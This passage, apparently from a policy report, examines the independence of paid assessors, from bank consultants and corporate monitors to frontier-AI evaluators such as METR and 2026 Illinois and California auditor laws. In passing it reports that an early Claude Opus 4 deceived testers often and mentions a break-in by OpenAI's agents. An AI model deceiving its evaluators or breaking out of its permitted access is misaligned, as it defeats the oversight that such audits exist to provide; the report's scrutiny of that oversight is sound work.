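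The code would not have covered all the cases it seems designed to prevent. BTMU had hired PwC for a voluntary investigation, not under an order. Standard Chartered's lawyers hired Promontory while the bank was reporting its own past conduct to regulators. Zagaris notes that some consulting firms say they do not always claim to be "independent consultants". The department partly addressed this gap by writing similar reforms into PwC's settlement.

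The 2013 code calls for the names of bank staff who commented on drafts, but many of Promontory's changes came from the bank's outside lawyers. Promontory's settlement therefore required it to document any change it made at the suggestion of a client or the client's counsel. This rule still does not cover changes a consultant makes on its own initiative to keep a client happy.

No published study appears to have checked whether the code made reports more accurate. The PwC and Promontory cases can't show its effect, since both firms had finished the work in question before the code existed. The department should by now hold years of records of disagreements and rejected recommendations, which it could compare with problems its own examiners later found at the same banks. A complete lack of reported disagreements would be a bad sign, since an honest consultant and a troubled bank will sometimes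 disagree.

### Foreclosure reviewers whom regulators had approved

After the housing crisis, American regulators tried supervised consulting on a larger scale. In 2010 news broke that staff at several mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and carry out foreclosures, had been signing foreclosure documents without checking them. In April 2011 federal regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants who would search for borrowers harmed by errors in 2009 and 2010. The regulators called this search the Independent Foreclosure Review.

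The servicers proposed and paid the consultants. Regulators examined each consultant's independence and approved its contract and work plan. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, and by December 2012 the consultants planned to review more than 800,000 loans.

The next month, regulators ended the review at 11 of the 14 servicers. Press reports put the consultants' fees at about $2 billion. By April 2014 regulators had stopped the file reviews at all but one servicer, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The servicers instead had to provide $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of about $890 each, along with $6 billion in help to avoid foreclosure. Borrowers did not have to show harm to receive the cash, and most never learned whether their servicer had made a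 mistake.

GAO's earlier report, *Foreclosure Review* (2013), explains much of what went wrong. A loan file could run to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review could take 50 hours. One consultant had about 2,600 test questions, while another had 16,000. Regulators also kept revising their guidance, jointly issuing 29 pieces of it between May 2011 and October 2012.

Regulators also told the consultants how precise the results from their loan samples should be, but not what error rate to expect. Consultants assumed a rate of zero in eight of the 14 reviews, 3% in three and 10% in the other three. As a result, some sampled about 100 loans in a category and others about 370. One consultant planned to look further if it found a single error, while another would do so only after finding five.

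If 1% of the loans in a category contained an error, a consultant who sampled 100 loans and looked further after finding one error would have a 63% chance of doing so. A consultant who sampled 370 and looked further only after finding five errors would have a 31% chance. Two borrowers with the same problem could therefore get different results because their servicers had hired different consultants, although equal treatment was one of the review's goals.

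Regulators had approved all these plans, but staff at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told GAO that they noticed the different assumptions only afterwards. The regulators held weekly calls with consultants and visited their offices, but they had no objective measures for assessing the samples and did not compare methods across consultants. The check on independence was also imperfect. In May 2012, a year into the review, the Comptroller's office dismissed one consultant over concerns about its independence.

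The evidence points more to poor planning and supervision than to capture, and it does not show that the consultants favoured the servicers. In practice, assuming an error rate of zero made a consultant more likely to investigate small problems, although it may look like a favour to the servicers. When a regulator approves an assessor in advance, it learns something about who will do the work but very little about how well they will do it. The regulators could have learned more by giving the same few hundred files to two consultants and comparing the answers, much as the colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

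### Compliance officers who seldom visit

The SEC's staff found similarly weak work by outsourced chief compliance officers. In November 2015 they published an alert based on nearly 20 examinations of investment advisers and funds that had outsourced the role. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Exam Staff Shares Observations on Outsourced Chief Compliance Officers* describes the results.

Some officers relied on generic checklists that missed risks in the client's business and covered rules that did not apply to it. Others did not know the client well enough to spot wrong answers in a questionnaire, or described its main risks differently from the people who ran it. Some rarely visited, and reviewed few documents when they did. These officers tended to have little standing in the firm, so they had trouble getting anything changed. Officers with many clients could also be short of time, particularly if the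 clients were far apart and in different lines of business.

Other outsourced officers were generally effective. They tended to have regular, in-person contact with the people they oversaw, and they knew more about the business and had better relationships with its staff. These differences may not fully explain their effectiveness, since a firm that takes compliance seriously is also more likely to pay for regular visits.

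Nearly 20 examinations are too few to show how outsourced officers perform in general, and the staff did not compare them with in-house officers. The alert is mostly about whether officers find problems, not whether they dare to report them. Spending more time with a client should help an officer find problems, but could also make the officer more lenient about them.

### Monitors imposed by courts and agencies

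A court or agency can also require a company to accept a monitor, usually as part of a settlement. The company still pays the monitor, but the authority has a say in the appointment and receives the monitor's reports. In cases handled by the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, the company normally proposes several candidates and the department decides whom to accept. The company must also promise not to hire the monitor for some years after the monitorship ends (a cooling-off period).

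Standard Chartered allows a rare comparison between consultants and a monitor, because the bank had both. Its 2012 settlement with New York required an independent monitor on site for two years. Although the bank was paying the monitor, the monitor reported undisclosed failures in the bank's systems for detecting suspicious payments, and in 2014 the bank paid another $300 million. The comparison is only suggestive, because the monitor had a different task from Deloitte and Promontory and arrived when the bank was already under close scrutiny.

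The bank's 2014 settlement also extended the monitor's term by two years. A monitor who finds problems may therefore keep the job longer, which is the opposite of the usual incentive when the auditee pays. This could encourage a monitor to exaggerate problems or keep looking after the useful work is done. Under the American Bar Association's 2015 standards, which Zagaris describes, monitors should therefore be independent of the government as well as of the company.

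Companies have long complained about the cost of monitors, and the Justice Department's Criminal Division narrowed its use of them in May 2025. Under its policy, prosecutors should impose a monitor only if the expected benefits outweigh the cost and the burden on the business. The policy also calls for a cap on the monitor's hourly rates and a budget that the department approves. The division reviewed existing monitorships and ended some early.

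In the same month, the Justice Department agreed to drop its criminal case against Boeing over two fatal 737 MAX crashes. An earlier plea agreement, which a judge rejected, had included an independent monitor. The new agreement let Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead, which gave the company more control over who would assess it.

Outsiders can rarely judge how well monitors do their job, because monitors' reports usually stay secret. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that the public had no right to see a monitor's report on the bank HSBC.

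### The allegations against Delve

In a 2026 post, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation software, of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they complied with privacy and security rules. The writer, who used the name "DeepDelver", claimed to have worked at a former Delve client. If the accusation is true, those customers could face fines under the GDPR and criminal liability under HIPAA, the American law on health data. Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained "a number of inaccurate claims", according to The American Bazaar.

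Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) also mentions the accusations, which it still described as allegations in May. The accusations deserve much less weight than the New York cases, in which a regulator collected emails and took sworn testimony.

If the allegations against Delve are true, they describe a different problem from the one in New York. Standard Chartered and BTMU knew what their consultants had removed, because they or their lawyers had asked for many of the changes. Delve's customers would have paid for an assurance of compliance without knowing that it was worthless. Some customers might not look closely, since a young company often needs proof of compliance mainly to win a contract and so prefers the fastest and cheapest supplier. But they would carry much of the legal risk themselves, so they would have good reason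 to want an honest answer, unlike a driver who wants a car to pass its emissions test.

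## How outside evaluation of frontier models is arranged and paid for

METR, the best-known outside evaluator of frontier AI models, is a nonprofit that does not depend on fees from the companies it assesses. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Between August and October, its staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic without payment, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports.

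Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for the use of their models. METR has also had access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The developers therefore cover part of METR's running costs in kind, though the value is not public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with developers among the subjects of its confidentiality policy, so some details may stay private.

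### Donors with a stake in the industry

Donations can also tie evaluators to AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the funding and staffing of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities fund many of the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member of the forum, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic fund.

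Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies going public. Some evaluators' future income may therefore rise with the value of the companies they assess. But one critical report would probably have little effect on a donor's wealth, so a donor has less reason than a client to pressure an evaluator. Bak-Coleman doesn't describe a case in which a donor changed a finding. His argument is mostly about independence in appearance, and he judges METR by its own conflict-of-interest test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

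Refusing fees also doesn't prevent friendships between evaluators and company staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw. Such conditions could lead to unconscious bias, although nobody has measured whether it affects METR's reports.

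### Evaluators with other sources of income

METR's funding is not typical. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, sells its services to frontier developers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, started with philanthropic grants. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they evaluate, and propose a pooled fund.

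The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are publicly funded, so they don't need fees from developers. But their access to unreleased models has depended mainly on agreements with the developers.

Large commercial firms are also entering the market. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it easily passes a test of dependence. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model, and sell services built on it. A finding that damaged trust in Claude could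 hurt that business. A ban on evaluators selling other services to Anthropic would miss this conflict, because it arises from Accenture selling services built on Anthropic's product.

The table sets out the terms. "Undisclosed" marks points that no public document seems to settle.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Free access or credits | Who sets the scope | Who may edit or redact | After an unwelcome finding |
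|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Access and tokens from five developers; value undisclosed | METR chooses its methods; Anthropic can decline requests for information | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say that it did | METR has published it and kept its access |
| Apollo Research | Grants in its early years; any fees from developers undisclosed | Access to unreleased models; credits undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Anthropic published one such finding in 2025 |
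| Irregular | Investors and customers, including developers | Access to unreleased models; credits undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | Access to unreleased models; credits undisclosed | Agreements with developers; details undisclosed | Undisclosed | The institutes can warn developers and ministers |
| Commercial certifiers, such as Schellman | The developer | Access to documents and staff | The developer chooses which systems to certify, against a published standard | The developer usually decides who sees the full report | The developer normally gets time to fix the fault |

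Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived testers so often. Anthropic reported this advice in the document it published with the finished model, and said that further training had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic could have withheld this criticism. But readers got Apollo's view through Anthropic's report, and they can't know how many other findings developers have left out.

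### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR never meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Developers have since given it a role close to that of an auditor. In its October 2026 announcement, Anthropic mentions its pledge under the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and presents METR's access as a step toward doing so.

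Outside evaluation faced its first hard test in spring 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR then published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the expected revision, with an appendix on the differences. It advised readers to rely on the review of the original. Outsiders can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic made its corrections. In the New York bank cases, regulators had to investigate to get the same kind of information.

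METR did not always have a firm right to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, though, because reviewers, like the bank consultants, can leave out whatever might provoke an objection.

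Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced new ones on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that it could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable.

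Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two critics of evaluators working alongside company staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The lawyer Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators can hardly get that access without risking the capture that he and Edwards warn about.

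### The November assessment and its missing evidence

On 5 November 2026, METR published its results on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two and that it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

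METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

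According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let these conclusions stand but redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on them, and it added a table of what it could and could not discuss. Even so, it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

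Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on current models, so the filing doesn't show that METR changed its mind.

These terms are much better than those PwC accepted from its bank. Anthropic could not rewrite a warning as a reassurance, and readers know that something is missing. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, so they have little chance of exposing a mistake by METR in either direction. This is easy to overlook in press coverage such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), whose summary describes METR simply as "an independent monitoring group".

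Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor turns private facts into public conclusions. He doesn't mean this as an insult, since the developer might otherwise share nothing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is less willing to accept the practice. She argues that the science of whether an AI system might escape human control is so young that auditors have no settled methods to apply. A financial auditor who says "the accounts are in order" means something fairly definite, but if experts disagree about what would count as safe, a verdict without the evidence depends heavily on who gives it.

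### A benchmark whose sponsor had the answers

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day in a new version of the FrontierMath paper.

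The full arrangement became public in January 2025. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch's contract with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and arranged to hold back the solutions to some problems so that it could test models itself.

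When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model solved about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. Still, readers in December could not have known that the company reporting the score also had the answers.

The contract's secrecy clause did more damage than the payment, because it stopped an organisation that might have been willing to disclose a conflict of interest from doing so in time. The payment was probably the smallest problem, since a developer could fund a good benchmark, even a very hard one, if someone else owned the questions and kept the solutions.

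### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required some companies to get AI audits since July 2023. Employers that use software to substantially help decide whom to hire or promote must get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates how often the software favours candidates of each sex and race. City rules disqualify auditors who helped develop or use the software, or who are employed by or have a financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor. The company being audited may still choose and pay the auditor.

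For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and for the notices that employers must give to job applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Each employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so an outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the software selected each group at least 80% as often as the most favoured group. The 0.8 threshold is often used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using it or decided that the law didn't apply to them. The published audits would then look good even if every auditor was honest. This resembles rating shopping, except that the auditee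 needs only one assessor.

New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about the law to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

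Neither study repeated an audit, so we don't know whether auditors favoured the employers who paid them. The mandate seems to have failed earlier, when employers decided whether to have an audit at all. Frontier developers are few and well known, so they should be harder to overlook. But a developer that can choose which of its models or practices an audit covers could similarly avoid having the others checked.

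### What the existing standards ask for

The most specific standard for independence in this field is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation by a third party. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise them:

- The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
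- It has enough computing power to explore and to repeat its tests.
- It has enough time for a thorough assessment.
- It decides the scope and methods, and how to present the results.
- It is open about its methods.

Most of these conditions concern the evaluator's freedom to work, whereas rules for company auditors mostly concern money. This makes sense because a developer can spoil an evaluation by granting access only three days before a launch.

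METR's November assessment only partly fits the list. The evaluators had ample time and chose their methods, but they could not decide alone how to present the evidence. They also did not ask for or get the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and worked instead from records and interviews. A standard written for testing models does not easily cover an investigation of a company.

The evaluators largely wrote their own rules. METR staff contributed to the AEF-1 standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Adan and colleagues think such standards may reflect the circumstances of organisations that already have money and equipment. In their sample of African projects, AEF-1 could apply to eight evaluations, none of which documented all its conditions for the African participants.

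The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, has published its own account of good practice. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that an outside assessor can do. The assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or reviewing the reasoning, examine the same safety claims with its own methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. The third job is closer to consulting than to auditing, yet a developer may describe all three to the public as third-party assessment.

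The report lists independence of judgement among the things that make an assessment effective, but it also assumes that developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. It recommends repeated rounds of feedback between reviewers and developers during broad reviews of a safety argument. Such feedback can correct real errors, as it probably did in METR's reviews, but it also led Promontory to replace "potential violations" with milder language. Readers can tell whether a change corrected an error or softened a finding only if the reviewer keeps the earlier draft and says what changed.

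### Whether refusing fees is enough

Losing access to a developer may cost an evaluator that takes no fees as much as losing a client would cost a paid auditor. Suppose a nonprofit spends $30 million a year, and its donors would give a fifth less if a major developer shut it out, because they are paying for inside information. A report that angers the developer would put $6 million a year at risk. In the deterrence condition, this amount has the same effect as a $6 million profit from a client.

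Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over the design of an evaluation (who decides what to test and how to score it) from authority over its infrastructure (who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models). They applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for infrastructure never rated above "partial" for independence. The only two projects rated "high" controlled their own resources.

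Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It also comes from only twelve projects. But poverty alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Canada, like Kenya, has no documented record of running the models itself in three joint tests by government AI institutes.

They have not yet applied their method to evaluators such as METR, though they plan to study high-income countries. Under their rules, a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own resource, and a provider's credits count only in part. METR would probably get a rating close to that of Lelapa AI, a South African company that designed its own tests, ran them on free Microsoft credits and was rated "partial". Bak-Coleman would presumably object that the rule on grants is too generous.

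METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and received deeper access by October, so criticism does not always lead a developer to withdraw access. But this is one evaluator and one developer, and cases where an evaluator lost access would be harder to find because the evaluator would have much less to publish. The terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, allowed a company to drop out without publicity, so readers would not know if a fifth company had done so.

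Some evaluators need access less than others. Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. An evaluator without access will, however, find it hard to rate a developer that discloses little. The developer's staff may dismiss the rating as uninformed if the evaluator assumes the worst, but making a best guess instead lets a developer with something to hide benefit from not disclosing it.

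Donors could also bias findings in the other direction. People who give to METR tend to worry about AI catastrophes, and an evaluator that kept reporting low risks might have more trouble raising money. But METR agreed twice in 2026 that the catastrophic risk was low, which suggests that any such pressure has limits.

Developers also need evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do this work, and each company that signed the White House accord must find an auditor by the end of December. A developer that stopped working with METR now would have to explain why and quickly find a replacement. METR's bargaining power will shrink as more firms enter the market, especially if a developer can meet its pledge by hiring the most agreeable firm.

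## What the 2026 laws and pledges require of AI auditors

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does little to stop a developer from choosing an agreeable auditor. It doesn't define independence and has no rule on conflicts of interest, so any of its six signatories could apparently meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor that also sells it consulting, or one in which it owns shares. The kind of work required is also open to interpretation. Anthropic's account of its pledge allows for evaluators as well as auditors, although testing a model is a different job from checking whether a company follows its own safety rules.

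Illinois will not require audits until January 2028, and California's rules for auditors start a year later. An auditor hired this month could therefore finish at least one annual audit before any state rule on independence applies to it.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits.

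The duty falls on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow it. (A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.)

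The developer therefore writes much of the standard that its auditor applies. A company with a modest framework can pass by following it, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. The same section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to compare some of the company's claims with the facts. But the compulsory audit doesn't cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, because they are in other sections.

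Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract or a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic does. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These might include the accountancy profession's rules on independence, but the act doesn't name a particular set of standards.

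The act does not require auditor rotation or a cooling-off period, and it does not limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one developer. A developer may also replace an auditor after a critical report.

Illinois relies more on disclosure. The audit report must name the people who worked on it, describe any conflicts of interest they have, and explain how the auditor manages such conflicts. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and be signed by the lead auditor. If the developer has materially departed from the rules, the report must explain how and recommend improvements. The auditor may therefore return a year later to judge whether its own advice worked.

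### Who can read the Illinois report

The developer receives the report first and must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions" within 30 days. The developer may remove trade secrets, information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law requires it to withhold. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

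The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the act applies the same redactions, so neither has a right under the act to see the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

Under another clause, any unredacted audit report that the agency or the attorney general holds is exempt from freedom of information requests. Legislators evidently expected the state to obtain such reports sometimes, perhaps from a willing developer or during a lawsuit.

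The auditor sees much more than the state does. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. But the developer may require the auditor to read this material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect real secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding later, and a second auditor would have few files to check.

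Under the version the state Senate passed, also on the Illinois General Assembly's site, a developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same amounts for the final law. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Senate's version has no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report, and it gives people harmed by a violation no right to sue under the act.

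The Senate's version also divides Illinois's cost of running the scheme among the developers. None of that money will go to auditors, whom each developer still pays directly.

### California's register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law.

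California's law regulates such audits but does not require frontier developers to have them. An audit that dealt only with Illinois law would probably fall outside California's rules, but the two states' requirements overlap so much that a developer may well want one audit to cover both.

The enacted text, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces along with earlier versions, sets these rules on independence:

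- The auditor may not have any interest or relationship "that would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as one.
- The auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the auditee.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee during it.
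- The auditor may not assign anyone whom the auditee employed in the previous 12 months, if that person's job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, what the audit covers.

The agency can add standards. The ban on self-review covers Desai's example of a firm that vouches for controls it helped design. It doesn't stop an auditor from selling the same developer unrelated consulting, although the general rule on relationships might. AB 1405 also doesn't specifically ban fees that depend on the audit's result. Such a fee would probably conflict with the general rule, but that depends on how the rule is interpreted.

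Licensed accountants satisfy all of these rules if they follow their own profession's standards, which do ban fees that depend on the result for this kind of work. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. CalMatters' page lists the board among the bill's opponents. The board is not on the Senate's list of opponents from 25 August 2026, the day senators added the exemption for accountants, which may have met the board's objections.

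AB 1405 requires auditors to give their report to the auditee but doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe its limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. Disclosing these gaps could discourage auditees from withholding evidence, at least if they plan to show the report to somebody. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years.

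Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency may then investigate. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. The law does not provide for routine inspections. The agency expected the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Anthropic supported the bill, as did A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the state was choosing a solution "before the Legislature has identified the problem it is intended to solve".

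### How the 12-month job ban disappeared

As introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in February 2025, California's AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after an audit. The clause had to override a California law that voids most agreements not to take a job. In April 2025, the bill's first committee amended it to also ban audits by anyone the auditee had employed in the previous 12 months. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, this and other amendments would "further restrict the revolving door between auditors and auditees".

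Both bans remained in the bill after another round of amendments in July 2025. The bill then spent about 13 months in a Senate committee. Senators rewrote most of it on 25 August 2026, 12 days after it left the committee.

| Version | Auditor's staff joining the auditee | Auditee's former staff doing the audit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Barred for 12 months after the audit | No rule |
| April and July 2025 | Barred for 12 months after the audit | Barred for 12 months |
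| August 2026 (enacted) | Barred during the audit only | Barred for 12 months, but only if their job involved what the audit covers |

An auditor can now accept a job with the developer days after signing the report, but the new rule is stricter than the old one in two respects. First, it covers job talks. The old rule covered only accepting a job, so an auditor could have negotiated with the developer during the audit and started work a year later. Second, the enacted rule applies to each individual who works on the audit. The old rule applied to the "AI auditor", which could be a whole firm, and left some doubt about whether it bound the firm's employees.

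Both houses passed the amended bill five days later, by 29 votes to 10 in the Senate and 60 to 6 in the Assembly. The summary for the Assembly's vote listed the Senate's changes as a later start date, the exemption for accountants and the agency's power to investigate, but did not mention the job rule. The August amendments also deleted a ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, although an auditor who did so might still be liable for fraud.

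### State recognition for verifiers

California's second law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government recognises as competent to verify AI systems. No company has to hire one. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can apply for IVO status, what criteria it must meet and how it can lose that status.

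The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant for IVO status manages its conflicts of interest and is free of operational or management dependence on the companies it assesses. Each year, an IVO must tell the agency and the legislature about changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must also take conflicts of interest into account.

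The law leaves most of the detail to working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies that will be audited will therefore help write the criteria for their own assessors. But they know the systems best, so criteria written without them might be impossible to apply.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

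In July 2026 the bill still called for a state commission to write safety standards. A California State Assembly analysis describes two levels of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for best practice. The enacted law has no commission, and its working groups identify standards for choosing independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Virginia also began with a more ambitious plan. Its HB 797 would have created a state licence for IVOs, as VPAP's *HB797* (2026) summarises the original bill. The governor approved a much weaker version in April 2026. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the act tells a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effects it would have. The commission's report was due on 1 November and had to cover other states' practices and the cost of a scheme.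 Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. (The group campaigns for such laws and advised on those in Illinois and California.)

### The European code

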